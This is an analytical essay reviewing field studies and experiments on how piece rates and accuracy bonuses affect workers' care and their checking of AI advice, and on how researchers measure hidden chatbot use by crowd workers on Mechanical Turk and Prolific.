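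Among these papers, only Huang and colleagues try to fit a model to a real person, and they present the result as an illustration of how to map data to the model, not as a test of it. One clinician read 38 chest X-ray cases and matched the expert labels in 44.7% of them alone and 39.5% with AI, a difference of two cases, while spending about a third less time with AI. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. By the model's calculation, this clinician should not have used the AI at all.

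The models are most likely to be too pessimistic about workers who take pride in their work, though it depends on what they are proud of. Fahn and colleagues allow for some pride by treating low effort as whatever a worker would do without extra incentives, which can include effort from intrinsic motivation. Pride could enter Yin, Su and Li's model in two ways. Suppose a worker values each correct item at v, on top of the pay. Effort becomes p(R + v), so this pride, like money, motivates less effort as the AI improves, because the worker gets most of the satisfaction from items that were already right. Another worker may dislike putting their name to something they have not read. If each unit of effort is worth m to them regardless of what it finds, effort becomes pR + m, and m does not shrink as the AI improves. A translator with m at 0.5 would catch half the errors with no bonus. The Wharton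 AI & Analytics Initiative advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is true of workers who care about correct results, but those who care about having checked may stay attentive anyway.

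## Field studies of piece rates and quality before generative AI

The contract models assume that workers neglect whatever the buyer does not measure. Economists tested that assumption long before chatbots, in repair shops, factories and mailrooms and on Mechanical Turk. Nobody in these studies used AI, so they provide no evidence on how often people skip checking its output. Most of the studies measured faults in finished work after a change in pay. They are the best causal evidence on when workers let quality slip, because the researchers could compare the same workers under different pay or assign workers to pay schemes at random. The results differ, and much of the difference seems to depend on how much a worker lost by doing a bad job.

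### Installers who paid for their own mistakes

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate of about $20 per unit. It guaranteed them about $11 an hour if their piece-rate earnings came to less. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%. An earlier version (Lazear, 1996) put the gain at 36% and estimated that the same installer fitted about 20% more glass after the switch. Part of the rest came from changes in who stayed and who joined.

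The 1996 version gives no defect counts to show whether the extra speed lowered quality, but *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) lists the published study among those in which quality was comparable under a piece rate and a flat wage. Lazear's explanation is that a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company knows who fitted it. The installer then had to refit it on his own time and pay for the new glass before getting any more paid jobs. Lazear also describes a second system, in which Safelite gave the repair, unpaid, to a randomly chosen installer at the same shop. Colleagues knew whose fault it was and pressed repeat offenders to improve or resign.

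The break-even formula from the fifty-cent summary helps explain why such a rule could work. If care takes up a tenth of an installer's time, and one careless job in twenty fails and comes back, careful work pays better once the replacement glass costs the installer more than $20, or one piece rate. The break-even figure for the summary writer was 79 piece rates.

Lazear studied one company, Safelite, which was an unusually favorable case for piece rates because it could count output easily, detect faults and tell who was to blame. He did not conclude that every firm should pay by the piece.

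### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) sought out jobs in which workers could not be blamed for defects. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran an experiment with 126 workers at five Fujian factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers did simple jobs such as packing devices or wedging parts into clock modules. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of products and did not record who had made them. A worker who forgot a label therefore faced little risk of being penalized. For the experiment, the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to its maker.

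After a normal baseline period, each worker spent one period, usually a day, with a bonus and another with only an encouraging letter, in random order. Workers earned the bonus for every unit above an hourly target that averaged 24% above normal output. The bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay. Workers produced 16.2% more per hour with the bonus than with the letter alone, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the defect rate was 72.4% higher.

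The size of that second effect is less certain than it looks. Workers made 9 mistakes per 1,000 chances in the baseline period, 12 with the letter and 16 with the bonus. On these raw averages, the bonus raised the defect rate by about a third compared with the letter, and the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.060). The 72.4% comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which adjusts for differences between workers. About a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added a tiny number to every observation. They report that the results do not depend on the number they chose, but I would still trust the direction of the effect more than the percentage.

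In the same adjusted estimates, the letter raised output by 9.4% over the baseline without raising the defect rate, so speed alone does not explain the extra defects. Workers could evidently go somewhat faster without making more mistakes, but they made more mistakes when they were paid only for volume. The factories still gained on a simple count, because the extra output exceeded the extra defects. Whether they gained financially depends on how much a faulty alarm costs after it is sold.

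The average also combines two groups that responded differently. Workers normally paid by the hour produced 29.0% more with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, and their defect rate did not rise significantly. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), reports a significant trade-off between quantity and quality only for the hourly workers.

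The second group was on piece rates throughout, including the baseline period. If piece rates had led these workers to cut corners, they would have been doing so before the experiment began, and the bonus would have had little left to change. The researchers' model implies the same, so this result is not evidence in favor of piece rates. Comparing the two groups' normal defect rates would not show whether piece rates lower quality, because the groups did different jobs. The hourly workers' results are better evidence of what happens when an employer starts paying for volume.

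### Envelopes packed with fewer errors

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues got the opposite result. They hired temporary workers through an agency for a two-day job in Chicago, preparing letters for a charity's fundraising drive. One group earned $9 an hour, and the other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Workers had to match each letter to its address label, add the right enclosures, and look up addresses in a long list so that no household received two letters.

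Looking up addresses is the closest thing in these field studies to checking AI output, because it took time, earned nothing extra and made no difference to how the envelope looked. Workers on the piece rate made 0.20 errors per envelope in this task, compared with 0.49 for hourly workers, although according to the multitask argument they should have skimped on it. They packed about as many envelopes as the hourly workers did, 13 an hour compared with 14.

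They also made fewer critical errors, such as sending Mr. Smith a letter addressed to Mr. Jones. Piece-rate workers averaged 0.0032 per envelope and hourly workers 0.034, but most of that gap comes from one hourly worker. With 35 hourly workers, a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.17 are possible only if one of them made about one critical error per envelope. Without that worker, the hourly average falls below 0.008. The piece-rate workers still did better on a test based on ranks, which a single extreme worker cannot dominate (p = 0.022).

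Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute the result to workers' beliefs about their employer. To pay by the piece, an employer has to count output. Workers who don't know how closely they are watched may infer that an employer who can count envelopes can probably spot bad ones too, and so take more care.

They tested this idea in a laboratory game with students, in which "workers" chose high or low quality and "managers" differed in their ability to detect low quality. When a computer picked the pay scheme at random, the scheme gave workers no information about the manager. Workers who kept the same role throughout then chose high quality about 20% of the time under a piece rate and 40% under flat pay. When managers picked the scheme themselves, those who could detect low quality usually chose the piece rate, and the others almost never did. Workers then chose high quality about 80% of the time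 under a piece rate and 30% under flat pay. Because the game built in the link between counting output and detecting low quality, it shows that people draw the inference when it is true, but not how often real employers who count well also inspect well.

The piece-rate group also earned more, about $10.60 an hour, and may have worked more carefully to return the favor. To test that, the researchers surprised another group with $18 an hour instead of $9. Errors in the address task fell from 0.52 to 0.33 per envelope, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the workers' backgrounds and the day. A raise of $1.60 is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement under the piece rate, although the experiment was too small to rule out some effect of generosity.

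Other features of the job make it a weak test of whether piece rates harm quality. At 13 envelopes an hour, the piece rate supplied only $2.60 of the $10.60 hourly pay, and it did not make workers faster on average. Workers also knew that they would be invited back for the second day only if the first went well, and that the agency could offer them future jobs. Above all, two days is too short to learn how much an employer notices. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues contrast their workers with the bus drivers in an earlier study, who had been in the job long enough to find out, and whose quality fell when they were paid for volume.

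### Pay and accuracy on Mechanical Turk

The best-known result on online piecework comes from Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, who experimented with pay on Mechanical Turk in 2009. Higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better, which agrees with the fifty-cent example. Mason and Watts attributed this result to anchoring: workers who received more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. The form of pay did affect quality, as a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

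Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay did improve quality on a proofreading task. They offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Some workers could also earn a $1 bonus by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. But workers promised the extra dollar unconditionally also caught 1.3 more.

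The effect of the unconditional dollar seems to contradict Mason and Watts, and another part of the experiment suggests why it occurred. Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their pay. Among workers with no bonus, the guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Workers without the guarantee apparently feared rejection and did extra work to avoid it, and a larger payment gave them more to lose. Ho and colleagues think earlier experiments missed this effect because the tasks were easy enough to do well for little money, or because the instructions had already shaped workers' ideas of what was acceptable.

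Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy improved quality only where workers who spent longer also did better. They call such tasks effort-responsive, and a buyer can look for that pattern before offering a bonus. The bonus also has to be large enough for workers to notice. Ho and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that offered 3 cents on top of 30 and found little difference between 14 incentive schemes. In *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers.

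Proofreading is a form of verification, so this experiment tests whether money makes people look harder for errors in someone else's text. A bonus of twice the base pay led workers to find only 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes on average. The text had a mistake every 25 to 35 words, and workers could spot each one without consulting anything else. An invented figure in a fluent summary is harder to find because the worker has to check it against the original article.

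### When paying for volume lowers quality

| Study | Change in pay | Cost of poor work to the worker | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear | Hourly wage to piece rate | Unpaid refitting and the price of the glass | About the same |
| Hong and colleagues, hourly workers | Bonus for volume | Almost nothing | More defects |
| Hong and colleagues, piece-rate workers | Bonus for volume | Almost nothing | No significant change |
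| Al-Ubaydli and colleagues | Hourly wage to lower wage plus piece rate | Uncertain, possibly future work | Fewer errors |
| Ho and colleagues | Bonus for accuracy | Loss of the bonus, possible rejection | More mistakes found |

The clearest harm occurred where the employer inspected little, could not trace a defect to a worker and did not make anyone redo faulty work. All three conditions were present in the Fujian factories, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Two comparisons that Hong and colleagues cite suggest that visibility matters a great deal. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had earlier offered a volume bonus for tasks whose quality management could observe, and they found no trade-off between quantity and quality. Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid referees of an economics journal for submitting their reports on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor,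 who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

Published field studies probably understate the problem. Researchers need good records to measure quality, and as Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out, an employer with such records can use them to reward or punish workers. Hoffman and Stanton (2025) caution in *People, Practices, and Productivity* that research on worker productivity comes from workplaces where output can be traced to individuals. An outsourcing chain with anonymous freelancers lacks good records of quality and often has no way to trace a fault.

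### What changes when AI writes the first version

A freelancer who gets 50 cents per AI-assisted summary has much the same incentive as a packer who gets a bonus per box. But the safeguards that protected quality in these studies work less well for AI-assisted work, mainly because AI makes a faulty item look finished. A customer notices a cracked windshield, and an inspector can spot a missing label in seconds. To find a wrong figure in a polished summary, an inspector has to read the source, which takes as long as the check the worker skipped and, at $30 an hour, costs four times as much as the summary.

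Inspecting only a sample saves money but weakens the threat of a fine. Suppose a buyer inspects 5% of summaries, the highest rate in the Fujian factories, and nobody else notices errors. Even if the buyer can trace every error to its author, the break-even fine is $159.50, the same as with two middlemen.

Making workers redo bad items is also a much weaker deterrent when they can use a chatbot. Safelite's installers fitted about three units a day, so a refit took more than two hours and meant paying for the glass. A summary writer can generate a replacement in a minute and submit that unchecked too. To restore the deterrent, the buyer would have to demand something a chatbot can't supply as easily, such as the source passage that supports each corrected claim.

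The hopeful result from Chicago is unlikely to apply to crowd platforms. The temporary workers could treat the piece rate as a clue to their employer's ability to spot errors, because the employer had chosen that scheme and made the effort to count their output. On Mechanical Turk, payment per task was the normal arrangement and the platform did the counting, so the pay scheme revealed little about a buyer's ability to spot errors. This is closer to the laboratory rounds in which a computer chose the scheme and the piece rate lowered quality. Fear of rejection, which made Ho and colleagues' proofreaders more careful, could still motivate people who use AI to avoid errors they expect the buyer to notice, but fluent AI text contains few of those.

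The older studies also can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. Carelessness could make the hourly workers in Fujian modestly faster at most, because they still had to put every part in the box. They produced 29% more with the bonus. In the fifty-cent example, a worker who stops checking produces five times as much.

Defect counts are also harder to interpret when AI writes the first version. In the factories, workers caused the defects, so more defects were a sign of less care. In AI-drafted work, most errors start with the AI. If a model gets 5% of items wrong and a worker's check catches 40% of those errors, 3% of items are still wrong after the check. If a new model then makes half as many errors and the worker responds by dropping the check, the share of wrong items falls to 2.5%. A buyer who watched only that share would conclude that the worker had become more careful.

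## Experiments on pay and the checking of AI advice

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer to every item, so they can tell whether the AI made a mistake and whether the person let it through, which a defect count alone would not show. Six such experiments bear on pay, monitoring and reliance on AI. Because the researchers supplied the AI, the results do not show how many workers choose to use it. Most of the six record whether people accepted the AI's answer, especially when it was wrong. This is closer to measuring verification than anything in the older field studies, but it is still an imperfect measure, because someone can check an answer and miss the mistake, or reject an answer on a hunch without checking it.

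### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Before chatbots became common, there was already some experimental evidence that people take less care with a better AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. They judged the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an OECD skills test. The recruiters charged their usual hourly rates, $40.25 on average, and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy. Some worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew which from the instructions.

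Without AI, recruiters made the right decision on 72.3% of applications. The 85%-accurate AI raised that by 2.1 percentage points and the 75%-accurate AI by 3.1, but the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. The worse AI added 0.29 points on that scale and the better one 0.08, a borderline significant difference. The evidence for an effect on time is much stronger. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on an application without AI, 19 with the better AI and 30 with the worse one.

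"Falling asleep" poorly describes what the recruiters with the better AI did. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it blindly, but they were right only about 74% of the time. They overrode it on roughly a quarter of applications, and the averages imply that they were right in only about 30% of those cases. Recruiters with the weaker AI overrode it almost half the time and were right in about half of those cases. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time on a decision when they believe the AI is reliable, as the contracting paradox predicts, but poor evidence that spending less time made them less accurate, since their main mistake was to reject good advice.

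Every group had the same bonus rule, so the results cannot show the effect of a different rule. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive but did not test this.

### Three ways to pay the same £1.80

Holstein and colleagues varied the pay rule. They recruited 180 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared beside the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. Participants could accept the answer with one click or solve the image themselves on a second screen, which didn't show the AI's answer. The AI was right on about half of the images. The researchers had picked ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better.

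Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. One group got 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second group got 3p for each correct answer and a flat bonus of another 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The third group also got 3p for each correct answer, but its bonus was 6p and applied only to the half of the images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

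| | 6p per correct answer | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers (images finished × accuracy) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

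Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. Accuracy was slightly lower with the flat bonus and slightly higher with the targeted one. A formula from Holstein and colleagues helps explain the difference. If someone has a probability P of solving an image correctly, the bonus that exactly makes up for their effort is the cost of that effort divided by P. People are too ready to defer to the AI when the bonus is smaller than this, and too reluctant when it is larger.

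A participant who would get an image right half the time, and for whom the effort of solving it is equivalent to losing 1p, ought to accept the AI's answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. At 6p per correct answer, this participant is better off accepting once the AI's chance of being right passes 33%. A bonus of 2p (1p divided by 0.5) would correct this, but the flat bonus is 3p, so the participant goes on solving images until the AI's chance passes 67%. Under the targeted rule, the participant is always better off solving below 50% and accepting above it, because the experimenters set the bonus to end at 50%.

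Real participants followed this pattern only loosely. Those in the targeted group accepted the AI's answer on 10.1% of the images that carried a bonus and 45.2% of the images that did not.

The flat bonus also let people who had seen the AI's answer choose to solve the image, enter the same answer and collect 6p instead of 3p. Holstein and colleagues treat the 45.4% in the table as evidence of this, but that figure doesn't distinguish copying from honest agreement, since a person and an AI who are both right will agree. The ten images on which the AI did better, and about which most human annotators had disagreed, provide stronger evidence. The flat-bonus group openly accepted the AI's answer on only 30% of these images but got 84% of them right, which is hard to explain unless they were using the answer they had just seen. One participant described being fairly sure, seeing that the AI agreed,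 and deciding to "take the additional bonus payment."

Participants also solved images faster than the experimenters expected. The flat bonus was based on 20 seconds per image, but the flat-bonus group solved about 23 images in five minutes, or less than 13 seconds each, so the bonus was more generous than intended.

The fall in reliance is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for differences in accuracy is much weaker. Those differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, an ordinary test would give a t-value of about 0.5, and the usual threshold for significance is 2. Holstein and colleagues report values of 5 and 6, apparently because their test counts the statistical weights attached to participants as extra participants. Even the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on the images that suit people best would probably not be significant in an ordinary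 test.

A buyer might not prefer the targeted bonus even if its effect on accuracy is real. People who received it reported more mental effort and finished fewer images, so they produced the fewest correct answers in the time available. The bonus also requires a well-calibrated confidence score for every item and a record of whether the worker accepted the AI's answer. A buyer who gets summaries from a freelancer using a personal chatbot has neither the scores nor the record.

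### Larger rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran a simpler test of whether money makes people more careful. Participants had to find the right exit from a large maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In the pay experiment, 114 people did half of their mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The researchers had each person work at both rates because people tend to judge a sum of money against a reference point, so a worker who had known only the higher rate might respond to it less.

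Their other experiments varied the effort of checking instead of the reward. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the mazes were harder. On the hardest mazes, they accepted fewer if the AI drew its route, because they could follow the line and see whether it went through a wall. A written list of turns (left, left, up, right) was no better than no explanation. In a test with 15 people, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

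*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used smaller sums and added a penalty. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always say they did not know. The researchers deliberately chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, though stronger models answered many of them correctly. In three experiments with 2,508 people in total, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while the rest had nothing at stake.

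When AI advice was available, having money at stake raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in the first experiment, from 11% to 16% in the second and from 7% to 14% in the third. In the first two, people could ask for the advice, and those with money at stake asked less often. In the third, the advice appeared automatically, so the people who did better must have overridden it.

People without AI got about 28% of the questions right, so the stakes restored only about a third of the accuracy lost through access to AI. Under the stated rule, people with both AI and stakes lost about 6 cents per question on average, though they could have said "I don't know" and lost nothing. People with stakes but no AI lost about 1 cent. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers, so their results show that people overrode wrong advice more often, but not that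 they checked it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an accuracy bonus on a job much closer to checking AI text. Raters recruited through Prolific and paid by the hour used web research to decide whether single sentences from a Google chatbot's answers were accurate. Some also had help from an AI fact-checker. One version supplied only search results and quotations from the sources, while another added the AI's reasoning and verdict. The bonus doubled the pay of anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

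The published results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, and it was right on only 60.5% of them. Raters without AI help got 67.3% of these sentences right with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Raters who saw search results and quotations got 73.3% right without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus did not help raters who saw the AI's verdict either. Raters offered the bonus seemed to work more slowly, so they probably noticed it and tried harder.

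The sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong are the best test of whether a bonus protects people from bad advice. On these, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters without AI help from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just statistically significant. For raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the published coefficients imply an accuracy of roughly 43% without the bonus and 40% with it, so wrong verdicts misled them about as badly when an hour's pay depended on the answer. Jain and colleagues ran the bonus groups with AI help a week later than their comparison groups, so other differences between the two weeks could have hidden a small effect.

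### Why money helped in some experiments and not in others

| Experiment | Reward | What a careful check involves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Tracing a route | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents won or lost per answer | Remembering a film or looking it up | More wrong answers overridden, but most answers still wrong |
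| Holstein and colleagues | Bonus for solving an image | Studying a distorted photograph | Much less reliance, little change in accuracy |
| Jain and colleagues | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | Searching the web and weighing sources | No clear gain in accuracy and no less overreliance |

The size of the reward does not explain the pattern. An extra hour's pay is a generous bonus, while the film experiments offered at most 60 cents, though that was more than the basic fee of £0.30.

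The form of the reward may matter more. The maze and film experiments paid for each correct answer, so any extra care could earn money. Jain and colleagues paid raters a bonus only if they reached 80% accuracy. Suppose a rater judges 36 sentences, about the average in the main experiments, with a 70% chance of getting each one right. The chance of earning the bonus is then 11%. If more care raises accuracy to 75%, that chance rises to 29%. The increase is worth about a fifth of an hour's pay, but it is an incentive only for raters who know roughly how accurate they are. The rule also rewarded stopping early. A rater with the same 70% accuracy who judged only six sentences would earn the bonus 42% of the time, because luck matters more in a small batch.

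Task difficulty is harder to assess because researchers in these experiments never offered the same bonus on both easy and hard versions of one task. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied more on wrong answers when mazes were harder, but they tested the bonus only on hard mazes. Difficulty alone can't be the explanation, because money still helped on the very hard film questions.

The explanation that fits the results best is whether people were able to check the AI's answers. Anyone with enough patience can trace a route through a maze, so extra effort reliably produces a right answer. Ho and colleagues found that bonuses on Mechanical Turk improved quality only on tasks of this kind. The film questions required no skill at checking, because the AI was wrong so often that people could improve their scores by ignoring it. Jain and colleagues' raters had to find sources and decide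 which to believe, and spending longer did not make them much better at it.

Other results from the same raters support this explanation. Giving them search results and quotations raised their accuracy by 6 points without any bonus. In a later round, raters from the same pool, many of whom had more practice by then, got 74.1% of the same sentences right without help. That was nearly 7 points better than before, whereas the bonus had added only 1.6 points. However, the bonus did improve unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong, which suggests that they had some ability they weren't using without it. This improvement was only just significant, and it was one of several comparisons.

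Hourly pay may also explain why the bonus had so little effect. These raters lost no money by working slowly, and the instructions asked them to put quality before quantity. In the main experiments they judged about 14 sentences an hour. If they were already checking about as well as they could, a bonus could not improve their work much. It might do more for workers whose piece rate gives them a reason to rush, but that is a guess that an experiment could test.

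Even where money worked, the effect would probably be smaller with a good chatbot, because workers gain less from checking an AI that makes fewer errors. In these experiments, the AI was wrong on about half of the photographs, two fifths of the low-confidence sentences and nearly all of the film questions. Under the pay rule in the film experiments, correcting a wrong answer turns a loss of 10 cents into a gain of 10 cents, so it is worth 20 cents. A reliable check is worth nearly that much on average when the AI is almost always wrong, but only 1 cent when it errs on 5% of answers.

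### When an evaluator can see how much people use AI

A buyer who cannot pay for accuracy might try to watch how workers use AI instead. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that being watched can make workers rely on AI too little. In the experiment, 450 US workers on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, accepted a half-hour job sorting images for a fixed $10. They gave an answer for each image, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results, and 30% of the workers would be offered the same job again at double the pay.

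For one group, the specialist would see only how many of a worker's final answers were correct. For another, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge them on how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their use of it was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers when their AI use was visible, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to switch. Dividing the fall in accuracy by the fall in switching suggests that they lost about six correct answers for every ten switches they avoided.

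Workers apparently worried that relying heavily on AI would look bad. After the task, they could choose which quality the firm would emphasize in public feedback on their profiles. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgment when that feedback would also disclose their use of AI. Reassuring a third group that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform made no difference. The workers' fear had some basis. Returning workers later rated one another for a new task in which their own pay depended on their partner's accuracy, and they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

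The experiment measured use of AI advice, not checking, and the workers' pay for the first job did not depend on speed. But it suggests a problem with one easy audit, which is to count how often workers change the AI's output. If a buyer treats a low count as a sign of laziness, workers can satisfy the buyer by making unnecessary changes. Paying them for catching planted errors is safer because the buyer knows that those items need correcting. The buyer should also count how many correct items a worker spoils. Otherwise a worker who distrusts everything could earn the bonuses while making the rest of the output worse.

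### Piece rates against hourly wages

None of these six experiments randomly assigned people to a piece rate or an hourly wage. Dell'Acqua paid by the hour, with bonuses for accuracy, as did Jain and colleagues. Almog paid a fixed fee for the whole job. The other researchers paid some or all of their participants for each correct answer. Unlike an ordinary piece rate, this paid nothing for wrong answers. So these experiments do not test whether paying by the item makes people skip checks that they would do on an hourly wage. Comparing the experiments with each other cannot settle this either, because the tasks, AI systems and participants all differed.

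The tasks were also quite different from most paid work with a chatbot. Only the film questions and the fact-checking experiment used text from a language model, and nobody had to correct a long draft. The five-minute limit on the photographs came closest to the pressure of piecework, because time spent on one image left less for the others. But there were only 30 images, so people who finished them quickly had nothing left to gain.

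Researchers could test the effect of pay on checking directly by giving every worker the same 40 AI-written summaries, two of which contain a known error, and recording whether the worker opens the original articles. Half of the workers would earn 50 cents per summary and could leave when they finished, and the other half would earn $6 an hour. At five minutes per summary, a worker who checked everything would earn $20 under either scheme, but a piece-rate worker who checked nothing would earn the same $20 in 40 minutes. The main outcomes would be the share of errors workers corrected and the number of correct statements they made wrong. With 100 workers on each kind of pay, each group would see 200 errors in total, which is roughly enough to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 55%.

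## Measurements of AI use on crowd-work platforms

On real platforms, workers choose their own chatbots and often have good reason to hide that they use them, so researchers have to infer AI use from submitted text, from what workers type and paste, or from what they admit. Estimates range from 1% of submissions to 84% of workers. They indicate how often workers have AI output to check, but don't measure whether they check it.

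### How researchers detect hidden use

A text classifier estimates from a passage's wording how likely it is that an AI wrote it. General-purpose classifiers do poorly on specialized text. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) gave ten ChatGPT summaries of medical research to GPTZero, a commercial detector, which identified only six as AI-written. They then trained a classifier for that one task, using old human summaries and new ChatGPT summaries of the same articles, and it classified about 99% of test cases correctly. But the ChatGPT summaries in the test were unedited, so a worker who edits the output or uses another chatbot may escape detection.

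False alarms are a serious problem when AI use is rare. Suppose 1% of submissions involve AI, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 5% of the rest. The measured rate will be about 6%, and about five out of six flagged submissions will not have involved AI.

Code in a web page can also record what workers copy and paste. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged people who copied text from a survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open-ended question. They needed a strict rule because 30.7% of responses involved some copying or pasting. The rule can still wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor, and it misses anyone who uses a chatbot for only one or two questions and gives it a screenshot instead of copied text.

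Pasted text sometimes contains signs that it came from a chatbot. One participant pasted a passage containing "Ask ChatGPT", a pop-up label from ChatGPT's interface, and deleted the label before submitting. Xu and Malkin also asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist (six of them chose Alan Turing), compared with one of the other 153 participants. A leftover label is strong evidence of AI use, but careful users delete it. Choosing Turing is only weak evidence, and the next model may not favor him.

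Asking workers whether they used AI is easy, but many who appear to have used it deny it. In Xu and Malkin's main Mechanical Turk survey, the published percentages imply that 39 of 49 workers showed a suspicious pasting pattern and that only 17 of those 39 admitted using AI, although they were told that the answer would not affect their pay. Some admissions may also be false, because a person clicking at random will sometimes click "yes".

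### The summarizing studies of 2023

The best-known estimate comes from a study that Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West ran on Mechanical Turk around June 1, 2023. They paid workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words, which they expected to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. They estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

That estimate rests on 46 summaries by 44 workers. The classifier gave 21 of them at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 of them at least 98%. The range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice between those two thresholds. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The researchers checked for false alarms using the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The classifier flagged none of them at the 98% threshold, but five summaries are too few to rule out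 even a high rate of false alarms.

In July 2023 a larger team, again led by Veselovsky and Ribeiro, moved the task to Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They paid 168 workers £9 an hour, gave no instructions about AI, and estimated that about a third used it. They then tested ways of discouraging AI use with another 720 people, whom they paid £10 an hour.

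The second experiment split workers into nine groups of about 80, one for each combination of three instruction conditions and three ways of presenting the abstract. Some workers received no request about AI, some were told to summarize the abstract "in your own words", and others were told not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image that workers could not copy, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table shows six of the nine groups.

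| Request and hurdle | AI use estimated by classifier | Workers who admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| No request, no hurdle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request only | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Image only | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Pasting disabled only | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

Combining a direct request with either hurdle cut estimated use by more than 40%. The vaguer request that workers use their own words had no clear effect. The direct request alone changed how much AI use workers admitted much more than how much the classifier found, so a buyer who bans AI and then asks workers whether they used it may mostly be changing their answers rather than their AI use.

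AI use may have fallen more steeply than the classifier's figures indicate. In the first Prolific study, the classifier flagged 9% of the summaries by workers who had not pasted anything. If those were all false alarms, and the same rate applied in the second study, true use fell from about 20% to about 8%. If those workers had instead retyped a chatbot's answer, the original figures need no correction.

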